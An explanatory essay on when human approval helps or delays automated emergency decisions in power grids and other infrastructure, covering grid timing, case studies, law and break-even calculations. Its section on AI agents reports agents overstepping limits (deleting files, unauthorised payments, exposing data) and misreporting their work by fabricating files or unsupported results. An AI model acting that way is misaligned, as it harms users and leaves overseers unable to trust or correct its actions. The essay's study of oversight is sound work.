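# Human approval of automated infrastructure decisions in emergencies: when it helps and when it delays

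## What an approval step is, and how much time emergencies leave for it

Software in an electricity control room detects that a city is drawing more power than the grid can supply, and proposes to cut off one district. The switches could open within a second, but an operator has to approve or reject the proposal first.

An approval step is a point at which a person must, or may, decide on an action before it takes final effect. Automated systems now propose or take emergency decisions in power grids, public warning, ambulance dispatch and road transport, and whoever builds or runs them has to decide where a person comes in. In a power shortage, an operator might notice that a sensor is faulty or that the affected district contains a hospital, but this takes time, and the shortage can get worse meanwhile. Whether an approval step helps therefore depends largely on the time budget, which is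 the time between the first usable sign of danger and the moment when acting no longer helps.

### Where the person comes in

Under prior approval, which engineers often call human-in-the-loop, the system acts only after a person says yes. If the operator is on the phone to a power station and misses the request, the district keeps its power and the shortage continues.

With a timed veto, the screen shows the same proposal with a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, and the switches open when it ends unless the operator stops them. This is one form of what engineers call human-on-the-loop. The operator may have the same information and time as when the system must wait for approval, but the default on no answer is different. This default is what the system does when the reviewer does not reply in time. It can act, hold, or move to a safe state, for instance by cutting off only those factories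 that have sold the grid the right to interrupt them.

With review afterwards, the system cuts off the district at once, and the operator then checks the decision and reconnects people if it was wrong. How well this works depends on how easily the effects can be reversed. A half-hour outage is easy to put right for someone who only loses lighting, but may not be for someone who relies on a home ventilator.

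With advance authorisation, people make the decision before the emergency. Engineers and officials might approve a rule that cuts power to certain districts whenever the grid reaches a certain state. When the grid reaches that state months later, the system applies the rule without asking again. The people approving the rule have weeks to debate it, but they cannot know whether a district will be sheltering evacuees from a neighbouring one when its power is cut.

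Much writing on automation places such arrangements on a single scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces a widely used version with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Prior approval is the fifth level, a restricted time to veto is the sixth, and acting first and then informing the human is the seventh. Advance authorisation has no obvious place on this scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale for a more general reason. It implies that more automation always means less human control, when good design can provide a lot of both. Advance authorisation partly supports this argument, since people choose every threshold and switch in a scheme that then runs without intervention. Shneiderman nonetheless classes airbags and pacemakers as having low human control,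 because they leave no time to intervene, and says they need very careful design and testing.

In a more recent scheme that deals directly with infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) recommend mandatory human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure, and full automation for stabilising a grid when people are physically too slow. They also describe a "human-in-command" mode, close to advance authorisation, in which people set the goals and limits. Some decisions, such as cutting off a district, can be high-consequence and also too fast for people. In those cases the scheme favours automation, provided that the designers have built in adequate safeguards. The framework is based on argument rather than measurement, but grid engineers settled on much the same answer long ago.

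### Who goes without

Choosing one district over another is a case of emergency triage, which means deciding whom or what to serve, cut off or warn first when there is not enough for everyone. A dispatcher with two urgent calls and one free ambulance faces the same kind of choice. So does a fire service that must tell residents of some streets to leave before others because the only road out cannot carry all the cars at once.

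When several people share a triage decision, it matters which part of it the approver sees. During the winter storm of February 2021, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered very large power cuts. In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, its chief executive told Congress that ERCOT sets only the total amount to cut, and that the local transmission utilities alone choose which customers to cut off (Magness, 2021). Those utilities work from lists of protected users. The *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, from the official inquiry involving NERC, the body that oversees North American grid reliability, gives hospitals, police stations, water works and people on life-sustaining equipment at home as examples.

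Most of the natural gas sites the inquiry team surveyed had no such protection. The power cuts reached some of them, which contributed to a fall in gas supply when gas-fired power stations were already short of fuel. The size of that effect is unknown, because the storm was also bringing down power lines to gas sites. An ERCOT operator who approved a cut of 1,000 megawatts (MW) had little chance of catching the mistake, because it was in lists that other people had drawn up beforehand, and the order specified only the amount of power to cut, not which customers would lose it.

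### The grid in brief

Frequency is the best single sign of whether a grid's supply and demand are in balance. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, producing current that alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow slightly and the frequency falls. It falls faster when the shortfall is large relative to the generators' spinning mass. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by staff of the US federal energy regulator, describes frequency as an indicator of grid "health". The normal range in Texas is 59.95 to 60.05 Hz.

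Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure at a given point in the network, and it can fall or rise in one region while frequency stays close to normal. Generators and other equipment disconnect to avoid damage when voltage gets too high or too low, and each disconnection can push the voltage further from normal for the equipment still connected.

Protective relays measure such quantities and open a circuit breaker, a heavy-duty switch, when a reading crosses a preset value. Some guard a single line or generator. Others carry out automatic load shedding, which cuts off some electricity customers in steps as frequency falls, to keep the rest of the grid running. In Texas, according to NERC, the first step comes at 59.3 Hz and removes at least 5% of demand, and the total must reach at least 25% by 58.5 Hz.

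The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) goes further by obliging grid companies to set up automatic schemes of this kind and to avoid any intentional delay beyond the time the relays and breakers need. Waiting for an operator's approval would be such a delay. On the continental grid, the scheme must start by disconnecting 5% of national demand at 49 Hz and reach 45% by 48 Hz; in Ireland the final figure is 60%. A rule that people approved in advance can thus disconnect nearly half of a country's demand without anyone approving it at the time. When operators disconnect customers by hand, the grid company must explain the action to the regulator within 30 days.

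Grid operators watch generation, power lines, voltage and frequency, direct power stations to produce more or less, and keep reserves ready. They work through remote-control software, programs that test what would happen if a piece of equipment failed, and many phone calls. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) point out that operators in a disturbance often face several tasks at once, each with its own deadline, and that some tasks must wait for others. They also note that an operator may go a whole career without performing some of the most consequential tasks, yet must stay able to do them. Approving an automated proposal to black out a district could easily be one of these rare tasks.

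### How long there is

According to NERC, operators usually shed load by hand when frequency or voltage declines slowly, while relays act without them when it declines fast. The clearest guide to what counts as slow is the set of rules that allow generators in Texas to disconnect themselves. At or just below 59.4 Hz, generators must stay connected for at least nine minutes. That falls to 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz and two seconds at 58.0 Hz, and at 57.5 Hz they may disconnect immediately. The time available can therefore change during an emergency, and if frequency drops into the next band during an early delay, operators can lose more time than the delay itself.

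On 15 February 2021, the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz at 1:51 a.m. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the whole grid. Operators ordered 3,000 MW of power cuts at 1:50 and another 3,500 MW at 1:55, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. That left 4 minutes and 37 seconds of the nine, which is the margin by which Magness told Congress the grid had escaped collapse.

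The automatic scheme helped little that night. The lowest frequency was 59.304 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which the relays start cutting off ordinary customers, and they disconnected only about 276 MW. Between the threshold that starts the generators' nine-minute countdown and 59.3 Hz, the main automatic scheme stays idle, so preventing a collapse depends on people. Magness also doubted that the relays would have prevented further collapse on a grid under such strain, even if they had operated fully.

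Other failures leave no time for approval. When lightning struck a British transmission line on 9 August 2019, the protection cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, according to National Grid ESO (2019), then the country's grid operator. Two large power sources and many small ones still dropped out almost together. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and set off automatic load shedding, for the first time in eleven years according to MacIver (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*. *What happened on August 9th*, from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), puts the time from the lightning strike to the loss of supply for 1.1 million customers at less than 80 seconds. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* records that frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 unfolded in about 90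 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) traces it to fast voltage rises and cascading generator disconnections.

The table lists these figures in order, along with two from the central and southern United States during the same 2021 storm. Some are limits written into rules, and others are the time that events or responses actually took. Only the limits come close to a time budget in the strict sense.

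| Situation | Time | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning fault on a power line, Britain 2019 | under 0.1 seconds | relays detect and clear the fault | National Grid ESO |
| Automatic load shedding, US | about 0.5 seconds | typical relay action once frequency crosses the threshold | NERC |
| Frequency between 57.5 and 58.0 Hz, Texas | 2 seconds | shortest permitted wait before generators disconnect | NERC |
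| Frequency between 58.0 and 58.4 Hz, Texas | 30 seconds | the same | NERC |
| Loss of generation, Britain 2019 | under 80 seconds | lightning strike to 1.1 million customers cut off | UKERC |
| Voltage cascade, Spain and Portugal 2025 | about 90 seconds | length of the cascade | Digital Substation |
| Frequency between 58.4 and 59.4 Hz, Texas | 9 minutes | shortest permitted wait before generators disconnect | NERC |
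| Power transfer above its limit, southern US 2021 | 20 minutes | last breach of the limit to the order to cut customers off | NERC |
| Forecast shortage, central US 2021 | about 19.5 hours | notice that the grid operator gave before a supply alert began | NERC |

Emergencies outside the power grid often leave more time for a decision, but the limit is nearly always less clearly defined. A wildfire evacuation order might have to be issued within tens of minutes to be useful, while a utility planning to switch off its lines before a dry windstorm, or a dam operator releasing water ahead of a flood, will often have hours. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and wind, terrain or the number of residents who need help to leave can shorten them. The time available for an ambulance call can range from a few minutes, for a cardiac arrest, to most of a day.

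Britain handles electricity emergencies differently depending on how fast they develop. UK government guidance (2026) on the Electricity Supply Emergency Code, a plan for prolonged shortages, excludes sudden shortfalls "where operational action must be taken at pace". The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, handles those. Its Grid Code lists both automatic and emergency manual disconnection.

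### Four parts of a delay

The delay between the first sign of danger and an effective response has four parts. Detection lasts until a person or device registers the danger, and decision lasts until there is a proposed response. Authorisation, which is the approval step, lasts until a person approves the proposal or a veto countdown runs out. It takes no time during the emergency if the action is authorised in advance or reviewed afterwards. Execution is the time it takes to carry out the action.

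This resembles an older division of automation, recounted by Shneiderman, into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. That list has no separate stage for permission, so it is easy to blame the human check for time spent on something else.

In the first Texas power cut, reserves fell below the level for the most serious alert at 1:18 a.m., and operators ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:20. Frequency was back at 60 Hz at 1:26. Detection, decision and any authorisation therefore took about two minutes, and execution took up to six, while utilities opened their circuits and the grid responded. The operators made the decision themselves, with no automated proposal to approve. But if software had issued the same order, the same utilities would have needed about as long to act on it, so removing human approval could have saved at most two of the eight minutes.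 Rules also set execution times. NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0162* (2023) proposed new timings for disconnecting more than a fifth of British demand, and a reviewer could use any minutes gained that way.

Authorisation can also be the longest part. On the evening of 16 February 2021, MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, was short of power in its southern region and close to the limit on what it could send there from the north. At 5:50 p.m. it asked neighbouring operators for permission to raise that limit from 3,000 to 3,700 MW. They studied the request and refused at 6:10. The transfer exceeded its limit again at 6:20, and at 6:40 MISO ordered 700 MW of power cuts. Here too the request came from people, but one from software would have needed the same study. The study was worth doing because overloads were already threatening the neighbours' lines, and approval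 would have forced further cuts to the power that MISO's southern region was importing from the east. On the Texas grid the morning before, a twenty-minute study would have taken more than twice as long as the generators' nine-minute limit allowed.

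## Arguments for and against requiring a person's approval

The operators who refused MISO's request had good reason to want to decide for themselves, because they could see how close their own lines were to their limits. An approval step is easy to defend when the approver knows something the proposer does not. A person who checks software's decisions in a control room often lacks that advantage, because most of what they know about the emergency comes from the same software.

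The four arguments for requiring a person's approval concern unfamiliar situations, value judgments, accountability, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. Each faces a serious objection, and the best reply to that objection often supports a measure other than prior approval.

### Situations nobody designed for

Engineers build and test automated systems for situations they have data on or can imagine. Some emergencies fall outside that range, and the system may then make a bad proposal without any sign that it is bad. A person can notice that something is wrong, because people know a good deal about the world besides what is on the screen. If the system has to wait for approval, the person can stop the bad proposal before it does harm.

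One argument for requiring a person's approval assumes that designers miss things and that a person will notice the problem. The first assumption is hard to dispute. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI copes with variation that resembles its training data, but infrastructure crises often involve failures that spread from one network to another in ways with few precedents. The system may then do nothing, repeat an earlier response or fall back on a routine that no longer fits. The second assumption is weaker because, as they also argue, stress narrows people's attention and makes misjudgements more common. Whether a person notices the problem also depends a lot on what they can see.

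Suppose a faulty sensor indicates that a transformer is overheating, and the software proposes to disconnect the town it feeds. The approval screen shows the same false reading, so the operator has no grounds for refusing, and the approval step delays the decision without improving it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human-in-the-loop arrangements only work "if the human can independently see into the loop". They doubt that better on-screen explanations are enough, because people rarely read them closely, and an explanation can be wrong or anchor the reader to the machine's answer.

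A better reply is to give the reviewer a source of information that does not pass through the system, such as a second thermometer, a camera or a crew on site. These checks take time, and a phone call to the substation can easily take a minute, so the argument for human approval in unfamiliar situations is stronger when there is more time to decide.

A second source of information is little help to an operator who no longer knows what a normal reading looks like. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the routine work through which operators learn and keep their skills, but leaves them to handle the rare, difficult situations that most require those skills. The first people to supervise an automated plant may do it well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

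Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from programmers and people who write with chatbots, and some of it is self-reported. Grid operators, many of whom train on simulators, may keep their skills better.

Practice is the usual way to keep reviewers able to catch a machine's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly work without AI, and that planted errors be used to test whether they still catch mistakes. Both measures take staff time before an emergency but none during it, so they can be used even when decisions must be made quickly. They also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the machine's. This guards against simply going along with the machine, but it lengthens every review.

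Bainbridge also pointed out that designers use a computer because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can. The person therefore cannot verify its answer in real time, and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. This severely limits most kinds of review, but it matters less here, because an operator can notice without redoing the calculation that the software is protecting the supply to a district the fire service has just evacuated. The argument supports a quick check for gross mismatches with the outside world, but gives little reason to have someone approve the details.

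### Choices of value

One argument for having an official approve each decision is that the right choice can depend on whose interests count for how much. Measurement cannot settle, for example, whether a dozen patients on dialysis should keep their electricity ahead of a city's water pumps. In a democracy, the people who decide such questions should have some public mandate, so that those who lose out can object or vote them out of office. A system that ranks districts and acts on the ranking makes the decision without any such person.

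The premises show that officials should choose, but not that they must do so during the emergency. A city council that debates a priority list in advance can hear from the clinic and the water company, and can ensure that similar districts are treated alike. The person available to approve a decision at two in the morning is usually a shift operator with no public mandate. Requiring approval during the emergency may therefore take the choice away from the officials who, under this argument, should make it.

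Supporters of prior approval can reply that officials can only rank the needs they have thought of, as happened with the Texas lists that left out most of the surveyed gas sites. A list can also be unreadable if software learned its priorities from thousands of past decisions, and officials may then have little idea what they are approving. Both points are good, but they mainly show that the list should be readable and up to date, and that someone should handle the cases it does not cover. Most cases would still not need separate approval.

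### Sixty seconds to choose between two districts

Suppose that a grid operator has to cut 20 MW and only two districts are large enough. One has a dialysis clinic with twelve patients in treatment. The other has a pumping station that supplies 40,000 people. Last year the city agreed a priority list that ranks the pumping station higher, so the software proposes to cut off the clinic's district. A reviewer has 60 seconds to object. (The figures are only illustrative.)

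The planners might have reasoned that many dialysis machines have a battery that lasts long enough for staff to return a patient's blood safely, and that a patient can often finish an interrupted session within a day or two. A city that loses water pressure may lose its fire hydrants, and dirty water can seep into the pipes. Dialysis also uses a lot of water, typically well over 100 litres a session, so if the clinic depends on that pumping station, cutting the station's power to keep the clinic's on might stop the treatment anyway. Planners meeting with a water engineer would probably notice this dependency, but a reviewer with 60 seconds could easily miss it.

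If the reviewer takes 15 seconds to read the proposal and 15 to decide, 30 seconds are left for one phone call, assuming someone answers. The call is worth making only if something may have changed since the planners wrote the list. For example, the clinic's backup generator might be away for repair, or the reservoir might hold enough water to last until morning.

The planners can deal with many such changes in advance. Software can read the reservoir level directly, and the clinic can report a broken generator on the day it breaks. The list can then protect the pumping station unless the reservoir holds, say, more than six hours' supply. That leaves the reviewer to supply information that nobody thought to connect to the system, such as a call from the clinic ten minutes ago saying that it had taken in patients from a flooded hospital.

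The reviewer can also make the decision worse. Twelve people who depend on medical machines are easier to picture than a slow loss of water pressure across a city, so a reviewer in a hurry may overrule the automated system's priority list even when it is sound.

On balance, the example favours a timed veto if the grid can wait 60 seconds. The list then stands unless the reviewer knows of a specific change. Prior approval would be easier to defend if the city had never agreed a list, or if the list were ten years old, because the reviewer's rushed judgement would then be the only one anyone had made about these two districts as they are today.

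### Someone to answer for the decision

People who lose power or wait too long for an ambulance can reasonably expect someone to explain why and to face consequences if the decision was negligent. Software cannot be answerable in this way. Sharma and Pursiainen add that autonomy blurs responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners, each of whom can blame the others. When a named person has approved the decision, people know whom to ask. That person may also take more care, knowing they will have to explain the decision.

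One thing that can go wrong is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for something they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The operators received much of the blame for failing to realise that a valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed.

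When a reviewer has only one screen of information and thirty seconds to approve a decision, putting their name on the record gives the public someone to blame but explains little about why the decision was wrong. It may also reduce the pressure on the people who could fix the cause.

One reply is to give reviewers real control instead of removing them. They would need enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse without being punished, and a log should record what the screen showed them. This is convincing for a dam release with hours to spare. In a fast grid failure, nobody can have that kind of control, so responsibility has to rest with the people who had control earlier. An official can sign the priority list, the utility can answer for keeping it current, and the supplier can answer for software that misapplies it.

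People can be held accountable for a decision that nobody approved beforehand. A European rule, for example, requires grid companies to explain manual disconnections to their regulator afterwards, within 30 days. Advance authorisation can weaken accountability, because nobody may feel responsible for a list that a committee of fifteen approved three years ago. Giving the list a named owner and an expiry date would help.

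*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. They rely on people to catch errors in ways that, according to the research Green reviews, people mostly cannot. The policies still reassure people, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt software that it could not defend on its merits. For example, a city might buy a dispatch system that misjudges a worrying share of calls, on the grounds that a dispatcher confirms every recommendation. Better conditions for reviewers would only partly solve this problem.

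Green would require the agency to show beforehand that the system suits the task and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The drawback in emergencies is that manual processes also fail people, and requiring proof could keep a bad one in place for years when a better automated one is available. Much of the research behind Green's argument comes from settings such as criminal courts, where a judge has far more time to decide than a grid operator. But the false reassurance from human approval could well be greater in a control room, because few outsiders know how little time a reviewer gets.

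### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan and carry out a series of steps with little direction along the way. They sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. Mitchell and colleagues collect examples such as deleting files without telling the user, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data. The researchers argue that testing cannot rule this out, because agents are so flexible that nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions. Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo, so a person should approve them first.

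An agent assigned to restore power might, for example, reset a relay that had disconnected a damaged line, sending current into a cable that people were repairing. To stop this, a reviewer only needs to recognize that resetting the relay was not part of the job, even if they know no more than the agent about the state of the grid. This argument therefore assumes less about the reviewer than the one based on unfamiliar situations.

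Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will stay within the limits set for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

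The flexibility of agents also makes them hard to review. They can produce steps faster than anyone can read them, and users who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention. An agent's account of its work may also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may therefore be approving a description that doesn't match the action.

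They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. This training would reward proposals that are easy to approve, which may be confident and oversimplified ones. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people may learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines, and reply that the tasks are too different. With a search engine, the user judges a page of results, but with an agent, the user must decide whether to permit an action while trying to keep track of a plan already under way.

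Limiting what the agent can do is a stronger answer to the problem of too many requests. If the agent's account has no permission to reset relays, it cannot do so through that account, however busy the operators are. This is a form of advance authorisation. Other software can check the remaining proposals against fixed safety rules, and a person can compare the agent's report with the raw log afterwards. Prior approval is then needed only for a smaller set of actions that the agent must be able to take, that are hard to reverse, and that can wait for a person to review them properly. Re-energising a line after a blackout often meets all three conditions, but an emergency disconnection usually cannot wait for review.

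### What law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in the operation of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but in nearly all cases it does not require them to approve each decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, suppliers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

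Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a person to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must confirm the result separately, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For other systems, a timed veto, review afterwards, or advance authorisation with a means of stopping the system could satisfy Article 14. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise read the Act as allowing fully automated operation.

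The requirement that a system stop in a safe state can be hard to meet. If an operator stops a load-shedding system halfway through, the remaining power shortage may bring down the grid, so designers have to work out what a safe halt would be.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI within products that other EU safety laws cover. A supplier that has lawfully sold or put into service one unit before the deadline can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A private utility that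 buys a control-room tool in 2027 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

In critical infrastructure, Annex III covers AI that serves as a "safety component". The 2026 regulation defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for power, water and roads, and its *Essential Services* gives them for emergency calls and dispatch. The table shows some of these examples.

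| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | spotting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | forecasting demand; warning the control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several |
| Road traffic | adjusting traffic lights to live traffic | analysing traffic flow without directly changing how the road operates |
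| Water and gas | sensing pressure in the water supply | predicting when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
| Emergency calls | classifying calls by urgency; alerting a call-taker that a waiting call may be life-threatening | transcribing calls and picking out keywords without ranking the calls |
| Wildfire | recommending where to send crews, or sending them automatically | modelling how a fire might spread, before anyone has alerted the emergency services |

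An emergency-call system that is classed as high-risk stays in that class even when a person makes the final decision. The tool that alerts a call-taker to a waiting call, for example, is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do about it.

For electricity, it is less clear which systems are high-risk. The Commission classifies one anomaly detector as high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions, but excludes another that only adds information to an operator's decision. Software that proposes which district to cut off would probably be high-risk. A supplier still has some reason to describe its product as mere advice to an operator, which is close to what Green warns about. An ordinary load-shedding relay is not in the high-risk class because the Act does not count a device that only carries out human-written rules as AI.

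*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is advice to infrastructure owners, not law. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

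According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance ends by stressing human-in-the-loop decisions, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of abnormal behaviour. The summary in *Joint Guidance*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency NCSC-NZ, calls for oversight mechanisms and for owners to include AI in their incident response plans. The guidance leans further towards prior approval than the AI Act does. When there is little time to decide, failsafes matter just as much as human approval, because they can determine what happens if the person does not respond.

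More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries contributed to recommendations that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The recommendations for AI agents are based on the view that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. Under them, people decide at set points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and operators can relax the approval requirements for an agent that proves reliable. Relaxing them makes sense for routine work, but an agent can perform well for years on ordinary days without facing a grid collapse. Singapore's government framework lists high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions among those a person should approve. Cutting off a district is clearly high-stakes, even when there are only seconds to do it.

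The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the broadest statement on 30 November 2026, when he called for countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will pursue this during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

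Whether Burnham's principle allows automated power cuts depends on what "control" means. If it means that a person must approve each action, an AI system could never cut power on its own, as simple relays did on the British grid in August 2019. If it means that people set the limits and can step in, the principle allows advance authorisation and power cuts that nobody approves at the time.

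## How to calculate whether a review is worth its delay

Even where governments accept advance authorisation as a form of human control, designers still have to decide which actions should wait for a person. Simple arithmetic can settle many of these cases. It needs rough estimates of how much time the emergency leaves, how much a reviewer improves the decision, and how many requests arrive at once. (The costs and rates in the examples are illustrative.)

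### How fast frequency falls

When a large power station suddenly disconnects, the missing energy at first comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, which slows them and lowers the frequency. *Inertia Adequacy in Transient Stability Models for Synthetic Electric Grids* (2022) gives the usual formula for a whole grid, treated as if it were a single generator:

initial rate of fall = ΔP × f0 / (2 × H × S)

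Here ΔP is the generation lost, f0 is the normal frequency, and S is the combined rating of the generators still running. The inertia constant H is the number of seconds these generators could supply their full rated output from the energy stored in their rotation. The formula includes a 2 because this energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing the generators by 1% releases about 2% of it.

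Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds loses 5% of its generation, so ΔP/S is 0.05. The frequency falls at 0.05 × 50 / (2 × 4), or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it takes about 3.2 seconds to reach 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding must start in continental Europe. The European Commission's regulation sets the British threshold at 48.8 Hz, which adds about 0.6 seconds. Either way, there is too little time for human approval, because an operator would barely have begun reading the proposal.

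With an H of 2 seconds, the continental figure drops to 1.6 seconds. H tends to fall as wind and solar farms replace large spinning generators, since most of these farms connect through electronics that add little inertia.

The formula works best for the first few seconds, before reserves start to respond and some equipment draws less power as the voltage drops. Planners can use it to check whether a grid has enough inertia for its automatic reserves to act in time. In one test in *Inertia Adequacy*, the grid suddenly loses 2,750 MW, and the frequency must stay above 59.3 Hz until fast reserves have had time to respond.

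The formula also gives a rough idea of when there would be time for approval. The frequency would take a full minute to reach 49 Hz only if the sudden loss were no more than about 0.27% of generation, or roughly 107 MW on a 40,000 MW grid. Ordinary reserves would normally cover a loss that small without any power cuts. Approval of load shedding is therefore mainly an option in slow declines, which operators already handle by hand.

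### When a review pays for itself

In a slower emergency, the reviewer has time to answer, but the answer may not be worth the wait. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares how often each of them misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and takes into account the costs of those errors and how common failures are. A similar test works for a person who checks a machine's proposals, with the cost of the delay added. On average, a review pays when

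p × d × Cw > (1 − p) × r × Cm + c × t

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the proposal is wrong | 0.05 |
| d | share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches | 0.6 |
| r | share of right proposals that the reviewer refuses | 0.02 |
| Cw | cost of carrying out a wrong proposal | 1,000,000 |
| Cm | cost of refusing a right one | 500,000 |
| c | cost of each minute of delay | 5,000 |
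| t | delay in minutes | to be found |

The left side, the average saving from errors the reviewer catches, is 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 per proposal. Mistaken refusals reduce this by 0.95 × 0.02 × 500,000 = 9,500, leaving a net benefit of 20,500 before delay is counted. Since each minute of delay causes a loss of 5,000, the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4.1 minutes.

This slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because delaying a wrong proposal may do no harm. If only right proposals suffer from delay, the break-even point is 4.3 minutes. The other inputs matter much more:

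| What changes | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| nothing | 4.1 minutes |
| the reviewer catches 30% of wrong proposals | 1.1 minutes |
| the reviewer catches 19% or fewer | no delay is worthwhile |
| only 1% of proposals are wrong | no delay is worthwhile |
| a wrong act is irreversible and costs 5,000,000 | 28.1 minutes |
| a mistaken refusal is irreversible and costs 2,000,000 | no delay is worthwhile |
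| each minute of delay costs 50,000 | about 25 seconds |

The table supports the common argument that a person should approve anything irreversible in cases where failing to act is reversible, as when a dam operator releases water onto a town. But failing to act can be irreversible too. If an operator mistakenly refuses a power cut and the whole grid then collapses, nobody can undo the collapse, and in this example even an instant review would do more harm than good.

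The table also implies that review becomes less useful as the automated system improves. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer's mistaken refusals do more harm than the errors the reviewer catches would have done. But designers usually estimate p from tests and ordinary operation, and it may be far higher in an emergency that nobody planned for.

The share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch is probably the easiest input to overestimate. Experiments have measured it for several kinds of automated advice, but operators can also measure it for their own reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests doing this with planted errors and replays of near misses. If the right answer to a past case is unclear, assessors with plenty of time can work it out, and the operator can then compare their answer with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

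Planted errors can overestimate d, the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches, if they are easier to spot than real ones. Real errors often come from a bad sensor reading that the reviewer also sees. If half of the wrong proposals have such a cause, and the reviewer catches none of those but 60% of the rest, d falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the break-even delay falls from 4.1 minutes to 1.1.

Reactor designers try to avoid errors of this kind by detecting each accident through different physical quantities, such as neutron flux and pressure. KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), a rule from Germany's nuclear standards commission, requires this. Where it is impractical, the rule requires other precautions, such as using different types of instrument and testing them more often. A second source of information serves the same purpose for a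 grid reviewer.

### When the cost of delay jumps

The inequality assumes that every minute of delay does equal harm, which is often false in infrastructure. In Texas, generators could disconnect after nine minutes at low frequency, so an eight-minute delay might have done fairly little harm, while a ten-minute delay might have brought down the whole grid.

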